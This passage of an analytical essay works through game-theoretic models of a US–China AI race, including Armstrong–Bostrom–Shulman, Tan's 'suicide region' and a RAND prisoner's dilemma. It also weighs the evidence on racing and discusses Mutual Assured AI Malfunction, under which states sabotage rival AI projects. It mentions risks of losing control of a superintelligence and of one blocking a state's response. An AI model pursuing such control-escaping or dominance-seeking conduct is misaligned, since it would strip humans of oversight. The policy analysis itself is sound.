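| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | When the runner-up's total overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | After 30 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 10 years |
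| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Before it even has AI |

Being slightly more careful therefore makes up for a late start only if accidents destroy most of what AI produces. The runner-up must also escape the winner's accidents, which Jackson warns would spread across borders in the worse scenarios. He adds that even if accidents do less damage, followers can learn from the leader's mistakes and do not have to repay the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the leader spent to get there first.

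### Do middle powers have anything like a small arsenal?

Britain and France are too far behind to be runners-up. On another episode of 80,000 Hours, the policy researcher Anton Leicht said that most countries without frontier models of their own should by default expect the risks of AI without most of the benefits. Some countries are trying to avoid this by building AI outside the great-power rivalry, though Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that the rivalry may still harm them. It is hard to find anything in AI that resembles a small nuclear arsenal, which a stronger state can neither take away nor safely provoke its owner into using.

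France has a domestic developer, Mistral, which publishes many of its models openly. In early 2026 the French armed forces ministry signed an agreement to use Mistral's technology. A national model protects a country against losing access to foreign ones, as long as it is good enough to run offices, write software and help defend networks. Like a minimal nuclear arsenal, it does not have to match the best in the world, but France could not use it to retaliate against an attacker.

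A country may not need its own developer for this purpose. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, and nobody can take back a model that a government has already downloaded. But running it for a whole economy takes many chips, which both Britain and France import. If the supply stopped, the chips already in their data centres would keep working, so either country would fall behind over several years rather than lose its AI overnight.

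Britain has relied more on its relationships with American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. AISI tests leading models, some of them before release, under agreements with their developers. This gives the British government early warning and expertise that few others have, but not control over the models. Britain's Trident missiles come from a pool that it shares with the United States, but a British submarine can fire them without American permission, whereas an American company can switch off a model that runs in its own data centres. Broader agreements are fragile too. In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a technology deal that covered AI, but Washington suspended it three months later in a trade dispute.

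Chip-making equipment comes closer to a deterrent, because withholding it would hurt even a superpower. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to mass-produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could threaten to stop exports even in a fairly minor dispute, since stopping them would kill nobody. But ASML depends on American components, and American pressure helped persuade the Dutch government to block sales of its most advanced machines to China. Customers could also keep using the machines they already had, at least until those needed repairs. Each threat would give them more reason to develop a replacement, which an AI leader might manage faster than anyone has so far.

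Neither Britain nor France has a choke point as strong as ASML. Britain's nearest equivalent is Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone and many data centres, but Japan's SoftBank owns most of it. Davidson's German example suggests that British and French factories, skilled workers and customers may be worth more in a negotiation. An AI leader would earn more with access to them until its own robots could build factories at home.

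## How does the belief that the winner takes all change a race?

A follower with a working nuclear arsenal could probably keep its independence, and it might grow richer by copying the leader. But a government decides how fast to develop AI based on what it expects second place to be like, and it may expect much worse. If it thinks the follower will get almost nothing, it has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, even when it knows an accident would hurt everyone.

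Three mathematical models help show how strong that reason is, because each has a term for the value of second place. The second-mover share (S) is the fraction of the prize that goes to the follower. It is at or near 0 in a winner-take-all race and 0.5 when the follower does as well as the leader.

The models show what a rational government would do if it held certain beliefs. The evidence on whether American and Chinese leaders hold those beliefs is weaker.

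### How fear of second place leads to cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions therefore reduce the risk of disaster but also the team's chance of winning.

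In this model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values second place, meaning a rival's success, at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, losing to a rival that builds a safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anybody is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, because the winner's identity matters only if the AI works. On the other side, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which costs it ε/n on average. It stops cutting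 corners when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the team takes full precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1. The last column uses a different formula, for teams that know one another's skill.

| Enmity | Value of second place | Two teams, skills unknown | Five teams, skills unknown | Two teams, skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 80% | 67% |
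| 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% | 73% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0% | 20% | 23% |

When two teams know nothing about each other, the danger disappears once second place is worth half as much as first, but with five teams it is still 60 per cent. The danger also depends on how much a team can gain by skimping on precautions. If skill mattered twice as much (μ = 2), two teams that did not know their skills would take full precautions even at an enmity of 1.

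Two evenly matched teams are more dangerous when they know each other's skill. The more skilled team always wins, but it cuts its precautions until its rival has nothing to gain by competing. Its safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If its enmity is only 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

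The model gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that the United States should race partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and to spend time on safety. In the model, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety level, up to the maximum, but a leader that fears second place gets less safety from the same lead. The leader must also want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

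Enmity could also be higher than 1, meaning that a government would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and his co-authors left this possibility out of their model, but Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that it might happen. Some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red", and officials who thought that way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it to avoid falling behind.

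### When is a race irrational but hard to leave?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asked when two rival countries would deploy an AGI that might be unsafe. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of the investment, π the chance that the AGI is safe, and D the damage that each country suffers if it is not. The country that deploys first can expect

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

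and the follower can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Each country wants to be first if L is greater than F. Both formulas contain the same expected damage, (1 − π)D. Subtracting F from L removes it and leaves

(1 − 2S)πV > I

Racing therefore starts when the prize reaches

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if L is greater than zero, which takes a prize of at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

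If I is 1, π is 0.5, D is 10, and the winner takes everything, so that S is 0, countries start racing when the prize reaches 2. But a country that deploys first can expect a loss until the prize reaches 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 6, a country that deploys first can expect to lose 3 (half of 6, minus half of 10, minus 1). If it lets its rival deploy, it can expect to lose 5. It therefore deploys, although both countries would be better off if neither did.

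A worse disaster does not slow this race. If D doubles to 20, racing still starts at 2, while deployment does not pay until 22. A larger share for the follower does slow it:

| Follower's share (S) | Racing starts at V = | Deployment pays at V = | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 15 | 11.7 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
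| 5/11 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

The gap closes when the two thresholds are equal:

I / (1 − 2S) = (I + (1 − π)D) / (1 − S)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in S gives

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is 5/11, or about 0.45, in this example. (Proposition 2 of the paper prints a different condition, which contains V and does not follow from the two thresholds. The formula above does appear later in the paper, as the share at which countries would wait until deployment was good for the two of them together. The answers match because L and F are both zero at that point, so their sum is zero as well.)

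The gap widens before it closes, because sharing the prize also reduces what the leader earns by deploying. The point at which racing starts is a better guide to the danger than the gap. It rises with every increase in S, but slowly at first, from 2 to only 3.3 when the follower gets a fifth of the prize. When S is 5/11, the follower gets five-sixths as much as the leader, whereas half as much was enough in the two-team example with unknown skills. A better second place makes a race safer in each model, but how much better it has to be varies between them.

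Tan takes S to be close to zero because he expects the first country with AGI to dominate its rival in every field. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from the Asia Society Center for China Analysis, rejects that assumption. Chinese models released around one recent Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the best American ones, at about a tenth of the price. If models are becoming a cheap commodity, most of the prize should go to the countries that use them best, and the follower's share could be large. The comparison is good evidence about today's models, but it does not show whether AGI would become a commodity as quickly.

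The formulas also understate the fear that Tan describes in words. He writes that the follower would lose its sovereignty. But if S is 0 and the leader's AGI is safe, the follower's payoff is zero, which leaves it no worse off than if nobody had deployed. Suppose that it would also lose something worth X, such as its independence. Racing would then start at

V = I/π − X

which is 2 − X in the example. If X were 2 or more, each country would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop its rival from having one.

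### What if each side thinks it is more careful?

So far both countries have had the same chance of building a safe AGI. Tan also considers a country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If the winner takes everything, its advantage from going first is

L − F = πV − I + D(π − π′)

where π′ is the chance that the rival's AGI would be safe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With a 50 per cent chance for itself and 45 per cent for its rival, the country starts racing at a prize of 1 instead of 2. If it puts the rival's chance at 40 per cent, it starts at 0.

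A larger potential disaster now makes a country more likely to race, not less. If D doubles to 20, even the small difference between 50 and 45 per cent is enough to make the country race when there is no prize for winning. Two countries can each believe that the other is more reckless, though at least one of them must be wrong, and both will then deploy sooner. Tan thinks the heads of several AI companies already reason this way. He cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who have all presented their own work as a safeguard against less careful or less democratic developers.

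For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited accident with AI would slow the race. It might convince both governments that D is larger than they had thought, but a larger D does not by itself change when racing starts. If each government blamed the accident on the other's carelessness, they might speed up. The accident could still slow the race if it made a government trust its own system less than its rival's. A country that gave itself a 50 per cent chance and its rival 60 per cent would not race until the prize reached 4.

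### Why did the same logic not cause a nuclear war?

Tan's contrast with a nuclear standoff is the most important part of the argument. A country that does not launch a first strike normally survives, so waiting is worth about zero. Let π now be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, and D the damage from retaliation if it does not. The strike pays only when the prize is worth more than

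V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With the same numbers as before, this is 12. It rises to 22 if retaliation would do twice as much damage, or to 100 if the enemy protects its weapons better, so that π falls to 0.1. This is close to Gallois's argument that France was not worth ten Russian cities. The damage deters because a government can avoid it by doing nothing.

Tan argues that a government in the AI race cannot avoid the risk of disaster by waiting, because its rival will deploy an AGI that is just as likely to cause one. Writing for the Lowy Institute, he contrasts this with an ordinary market, where nobody would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. A country in a winner-take-all race would build it anyway, because it expects to be caught in the explosion whoever is responsible.

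Everything depends on the assumption that waiting does not make a disaster less likely. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if a country holds back. If nobody deploys, both get zero. With S at 0, racing then starts at

V = (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

Tan's model fixes q at 1, which gives a threshold of 2. The threshold rises to 4 if q is 0.8, 7 if it is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.2, and 12 if it is 0, the same as in the nuclear standoff. The size of the disaster matters again whenever q is below 1, so a government that is only fairly sure its rival would go ahead has some reason for restraint, even if it expects to get nothing from second place.

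Waiting may also give researchers time to make AGI safer. Tan assumes that π rises with the time they spend on safety, but he compares the two countries at a single moment, which leaves out this benefit of waiting. If a delay raised π from 0.5 to 0.75, racing would start at 1.3 and deployment would become worthwhile at 4.7, so the gap would be much smaller. A leader could safely take that time if it knew that its rival was years from AGI. Tan accepts this, but warns that better information could make the end of the race more dangerous, because a follower that saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

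### RAND's more hopeful model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that two countries may be able to hold back. In its model, the countries choose once, simultaneously, between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of second place. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger this creates.

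A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the normal pace gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Suppose A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 15. The table shows a country's expected payoff when second place is worth nothing and when it is worth 40.

| What happens | If B = 0 | If B = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 50 | 70 |
| It accelerates and its rival does not | 55 | 67 |
| Its rival accelerates and it does not | 15 | 43 |
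| Both accelerate | 35 | 55 |

If second place is worth nothing, each country does better to accelerate, whether its rival holds back (55 beats 50) or accelerates (35 beats 15). Both end up with 35 when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If second place is worth 40, a country does better to hold back if its rival does, because 70 beats 67, but it still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates. This is a coordination game, with the same form as the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when B, the value of second place, passes 25.

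Tan's cancellation also occurs in this model, but only in the last two rows. If the rival accelerates, c applies whatever the country does, so it cannot affect the country's choice. If the rival holds back, accelerating would create a new danger, and c counts in full. Tan recognizes this difference and argues that the rivals he considers are already racing, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins. The distinction is less clear in practice, because countries will spend years developing AGI and can change pace along the way.

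How confident must a country be that its rival will hold back? In the RAND model, holding back is the better choice if that probability is greater than

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

| Value of second place (B) | Gain from accelerating, before the shared cost | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Certainty is not enough |
| 25 | 15 | 100% |
| 40 | 12 | 80% |
| 60 | 8 | 53% |
| 80 | 4 | 27% |

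The hopeful result is therefore fragile when second place is only moderately good. A government that valued second place at 40 would still accelerate if it saw a one-in-four chance that its rival would. In this case, though, a worse disaster makes restraint easier. If c were 30 instead of 15, the same government would need only 40 per cent confidence that its rival would hold back to do so itself.

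Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly whether to accelerate or hold back until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose that second place is worth nothing, so that a country gains a net 5 by accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the country will hold back as long as doing so earns it about 0.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, holding back must earn 5 more. Holding back might earn more than accelerating if rushed products failed and drove customers away. Second place therefore matters more when countries expect AGI soon. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if a rival does, but the threat works only if they can detect the rival's acceleration.

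*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a more elaborate model and reaches a more pessimistic result. In the model, the United States and China start in a prisoner's dilemma and end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the highest growth. Repeated play makes the outcome worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation could emerge once Root adds shared dangers that build up over time.

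The basic RAND model also assumes that both governments agree about the benefits and risks, which may be its least realistic feature. Suppose that American leaders think second place is worth nothing and Chinese leaders think it is worth 60. The United States will accelerate no matter what China does. China would prefer that both held back, but its best response to an accelerating rival is to accelerate too, so both countries race even though only one government believes the winner takes all.

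### Do American leaders think the winner takes all?

American officials describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

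Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) traces this language to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The article also describes how the meaning of winning has changed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, some Biden administration officials came to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate for good. This is very close to believing that S is zero, and it helps explain why they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips.

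Several of Trump's advisers thought differently. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, said winning meant a world that ran on American technology rather than Chinese. A country can lose that contest and still have a large share of the market, so officials who talk about winning in this sense may not believe that the winner takes all.

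The United States has also acted in ways that don't fit a pure winner-take-all belief. It has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently been racing. A government that feared for its independence if China got AGI first would have little reason to let China buy the means to build it. But governments do not always act on one view, and Nvidia had lobbied hard against the restrictions.

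Companies have their own reasons to talk about a race. Transformer repeats a report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models set up a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

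A statement that helps the speaker win a contract or avoid a regulation is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. These speakers may still have been sincere, and some had worried about AGI long before they had anything to sell. Sincere or not, their statements can shape what Congress and the Chinese government expect.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China is not racing, the United States can lower its estimate of q, the chance that China would deploy a dangerous AGI if the United States held back. In the winner-take-all example, lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the threshold for racing from 4 to 10.

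Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think it is far from clear that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

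China's published plans support much of this. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China does mention general AI, but says only that it will "explore" development paths for it. The government's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Even the 2017 plan that alarmed Washington set a fairly ordinary target. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* puts that target at about $190 billion for the Chinese AI industry in 2030, which is below one commercial forecast for the American market that year.

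China's spending also suggests that it does not see a winner-takes-all race. Transformer notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require. Chinese companies have also given away some of their best models. That would be strange for a country that expected the winner to take everything, but it makes sense for a follower that wants others to build on its technology.

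Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near. They thought it unclear whether China's top leaders wanted AGI as Americans usually define it. On their account, the race to AGI is between American companies. If so, the five-team column of the Armstrong table may be a better guide to the danger than the two-team column, since several companies that fear second place can cut corners even if China isn't racing.

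There are reasons to be cautious about the accounts that doubt China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so its emphasis on practical uses may reflect that shortage rather than a preference. A secret government project would not appear in a published plan. The accounts are less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues draw on the same work.

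There is fairly good evidence that China's public policy in 2025 and 2026 was not organized around reaching AGI first. The evidence is much weaker on what China would do if it or the United States came close to having AGI. That question is harder, and it matters more to an American official trying to estimate q, because a country that never set out to be first might still deploy a dangerous system once it had one.

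### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the language of a race might be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. The RAND model shows how this could happen without any change in the technology. If second place is worth 40, a Chinese government that is 85 per cent confident of American restraint will hold back. If a few speeches and slogans from Washington reduce its confidence to 75 per cent, it will accelerate, and American officials can then cite the acceleration as proof that they were right.

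The direct evidence for this effect is anecdotal. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before a large AI conference opened in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The same argument appears in Washington. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for cooperation on AI regulation alongside two Chinese scientists in 2026, the head of a Meta-funded advocacy group accused lawmakers like him of falling for Chinese propaganda.

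Milder language would not remove the danger if second place really were disastrous. A government that wrongly believed it could live with falling behind might lose far more than one that raced unnecessarily. This is the best reason for American officials to take the winner-take-all view seriously while they are unsure whether it is true. But the models also show that, if the view is false, believing it could lead two countries to deploy systems that neither trusts, even though both would otherwise have been willing to wait.

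Talk of a race has not made cooperation impossible. In May 2026 Transformer noted that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was to lead them for the United States, although he had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

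## Would fear of losing lead a state to attack a rival's AI programme?

A government that expects to lose its independence if it comes second can try to win the race or try to stop its rival from finishing. Stopping the rival by force would be a preventive attack, like Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria. But Israel was much stronger than either country. A state that is behind in AI would be attacking the leader, which would probably have a nuclear arsenal that the attack left intact.

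Desperate states have sometimes attacked stronger ones. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of Japan in 1941. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. But the United States could not destroy Japan's cities within an hour in 1941, as it could China's today.

### What would tip the decision?

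Kroenig's inequality for nuclear crises, with a few more terms, shows what a follower would have to weigh. A preventive attack is worthwhile if

r × C < d × f × L

Here r is the risk that the attack leads to nuclear war, C is what the follower would lose in such a war, and L is what it would lose if the leader came to dominate it. The follower's estimate of its chance of being dominated if it waits is d, and f is the fraction of that chance that an attack would remove.

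The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that the follower would accept if it thought such a war would be twice as bad as domination.

| Chance of domination if the follower waits | Attack removes a quarter of the danger | Attack removes three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 90% | 11.25% | 33.75% |

Missile strikes on the American or Chinese mainland would surely carry more than a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, so a follower that trusted its arsenal should rule them out. A covert cyberattack might carry much less risk, and could look worthwhile even to a follower only moderately worried about losing.

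The follower's belief about domination matters most, because it could be almost anything. It would be near the top of the table if the follower accepted Fearon's argument that AI cannot reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, and near the bottom if it accepted the dominance argument. Attitudes to war also matter, since every figure in the table would double if the follower's leaders thought domination was as bad as nuclear war.

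The leader could try to reassure the follower by promising not to exploit its advantage, but it would struggle to make that promise credible, which is known as the commitment problem. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do that would bind it once it was dominant. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He adds that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, since subduing it could still be expensive and would sacrifice the gains from trade. Chinese leaders would have to decide how far to rely on this restraint.

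### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They think a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. They expect each superpower to disable any project that seems likely to give another a monopoly, by means ranging from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres.

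Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's AI projects, much as the superpowers deterred nuclear attack by threatening each other's cities. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, because a government that expects to lose its project has little reason to bid for dominance. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They would combine deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

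In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage dangerous projects in any case, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence. Even if they are right about the threats, their recommendation could be wrong, because states might sabotage each other's projects without ever reaching a stable standoff, as happens in Root's model of the race.

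Critics doubt that nuclear deterrence is a good model for MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that the victim is highly likely to retaliate. Michael Mazarr of RAND goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to do so without suffering retaliation.

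This seems right, and it is the most important difference between the two systems. A government with a second-strike capability can wait, because it can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, the follower has to act before the leader has done anything violent, because a completed superintelligence might be able to prevent the response. That makes MAIM more like the bombing of Iraq's reactor than Britain's submarine patrols.

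### When would a government know it was time to act?

A deterrent threat works only if the other side knows what will trigger it. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet the usual requirements for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to impose consequences on anyone who crosses it.

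Delaney thinks the nearest thing to a red line is the point where AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates, but this is a matter of degree. If the leader's pace of progress rose by 6 per cent a month, it would double in a year, yet no month would look very different from the one before. The leader could also add computing power in small steps, none of them large enough to provoke an attack.

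In reply to this objection, Delaney argues that uncertainty about the red line can also deter. NATO countries do not say exactly what a Russian aircraft or drone would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew they would never shoot. Delaney adds that the follower could show where its limits were by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

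These replies work best when mistakes do little harm. If NATO lets one drone go, it can shoot down the next. A follower that waited too long to stop a superintelligence might not get another chance, so it would be inclined to act early, when the evidence was weakest. In a commentary that Mazarr quotes, he, Mueller and Iskander Rehman warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

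A state considering an attack would often have poor evidence of its rival's progress, the problem raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation and internal data, was very uncertain how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information.

Suppose the follower's spies would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if the leader really was months away from superintelligence, and 20 per cent of the time if it was not. If the chance that the leader is that close is 10 per cent, an alarm will be right about 31 per cent of the time:

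(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

If a follower attacked after every alarm, more than two-thirds of its attacks would be mistakes. The United States made this kind of mistake in Iraq in 2003, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Delaney is more optimistic about China's ability to follow American progress. American companies probably cannot keep their technical advances secret from Chinese intelligence, and he expects even an intelligence explosion to take months or years, long enough for China to notice. But predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is harder than stealing plans. He also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China might misinterpret even accurate intelligence.

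Two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a slower race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks the main danger is speed, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but governments may be even less transparent when they are in a hurry.

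### How much could an attack achieve?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that either country could carry out the threat, arguing that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that finished its superintelligence before the attack could also block it. The threat would then give a state a reason to hurry and to hide its work, which is the opposite of what MAIM is meant to do.

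Delaney replies that computing power is currently concentrated in a fairly small number of places, and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money. He counts an attack as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months, so it would not have to destroy everything. Even a convincing claim to have tampered with a model might stop the United States from trusting it with military tasks.

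A six-month delay could matter a great deal in a close race. Raschka measured China's lag at three months. If American progress stopped for six months while Chinese progress continued at its old pace, China would end up three months ahead. A raid on a reactor does not usually change who is ahead in this way, because it sets back the target without advancing the attacker.

But if China took the lead in this way, the United States would have the same reason to attack that China had. Delaney therefore thinks China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American ones. That would be a much better outcome, but each country would need to be able to check that the other was complying.

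The damage an attack does also affects how the victim is likely to respond. Mueller argues that the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably do much to discourage large attacks on either country's infrastructure, and that there must be some level of damage below which nobody would expect a nuclear reply. An attacker that stayed below that level might also hide its responsibility, and threats of retaliation do little to deter a state that expects to escape blame. However, the follower would have to choose between a small attack that the leader could recover from quickly and a large one that might start a war.

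Threatening to attack the follower's AI project in return may not help the leader either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might happily sacrifice its own project to destroy the leader's, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. If both countries lost their advanced AI projects, the follower would at least no longer be behind. To deter the follower, the leader would have to threaten something worse than the loss of its project, and that threat would be harder to believe if the original attack had killed nobody.

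In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so states are evidently willing to treat such buildings as military targets. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and neither Gulf state had nuclear weapons. The attack is therefore weak evidence of whether China would bomb a data centre in Virginia in peacetime.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims and gives each a rough probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

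1. China will expect a one-sided American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow the development of superintelligence. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States carries on, which is when a larger war would be most likely. This is because there is a 42 per cent chance that the first two claims are both true (0.7 × 0.6), and in two-fifths of those cases the United States does not back down.

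These numbers are one analyst's judgment, and the three claims affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it thinks the United States will escalate. If the American government expects China to attack and expects to back down in response, it may decide not to race openly, and China might then not attack.

The first claim also covers more than conquest. Delaney counts China as almost powerless if the Communist Party has lost power or if China is no longer a great power. He doubts the claim mainly because China has nuclear weapons. These might protect it from invasion, but they could not stop a much faster-growing American economy from reducing it to a minor power. Chinese leaders would be unhappy about that, but they would have less reason to risk their cities over it than over an invasion.

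### The leader's temptation to attack

The leader may also have a reason to attack. If it builds AGI first, it could try to stop the follower from building its own. The leader would then have the same role in the commitment problem as the established power in the nuclear examples.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out four groups of variables that should affect the pressure to attack:

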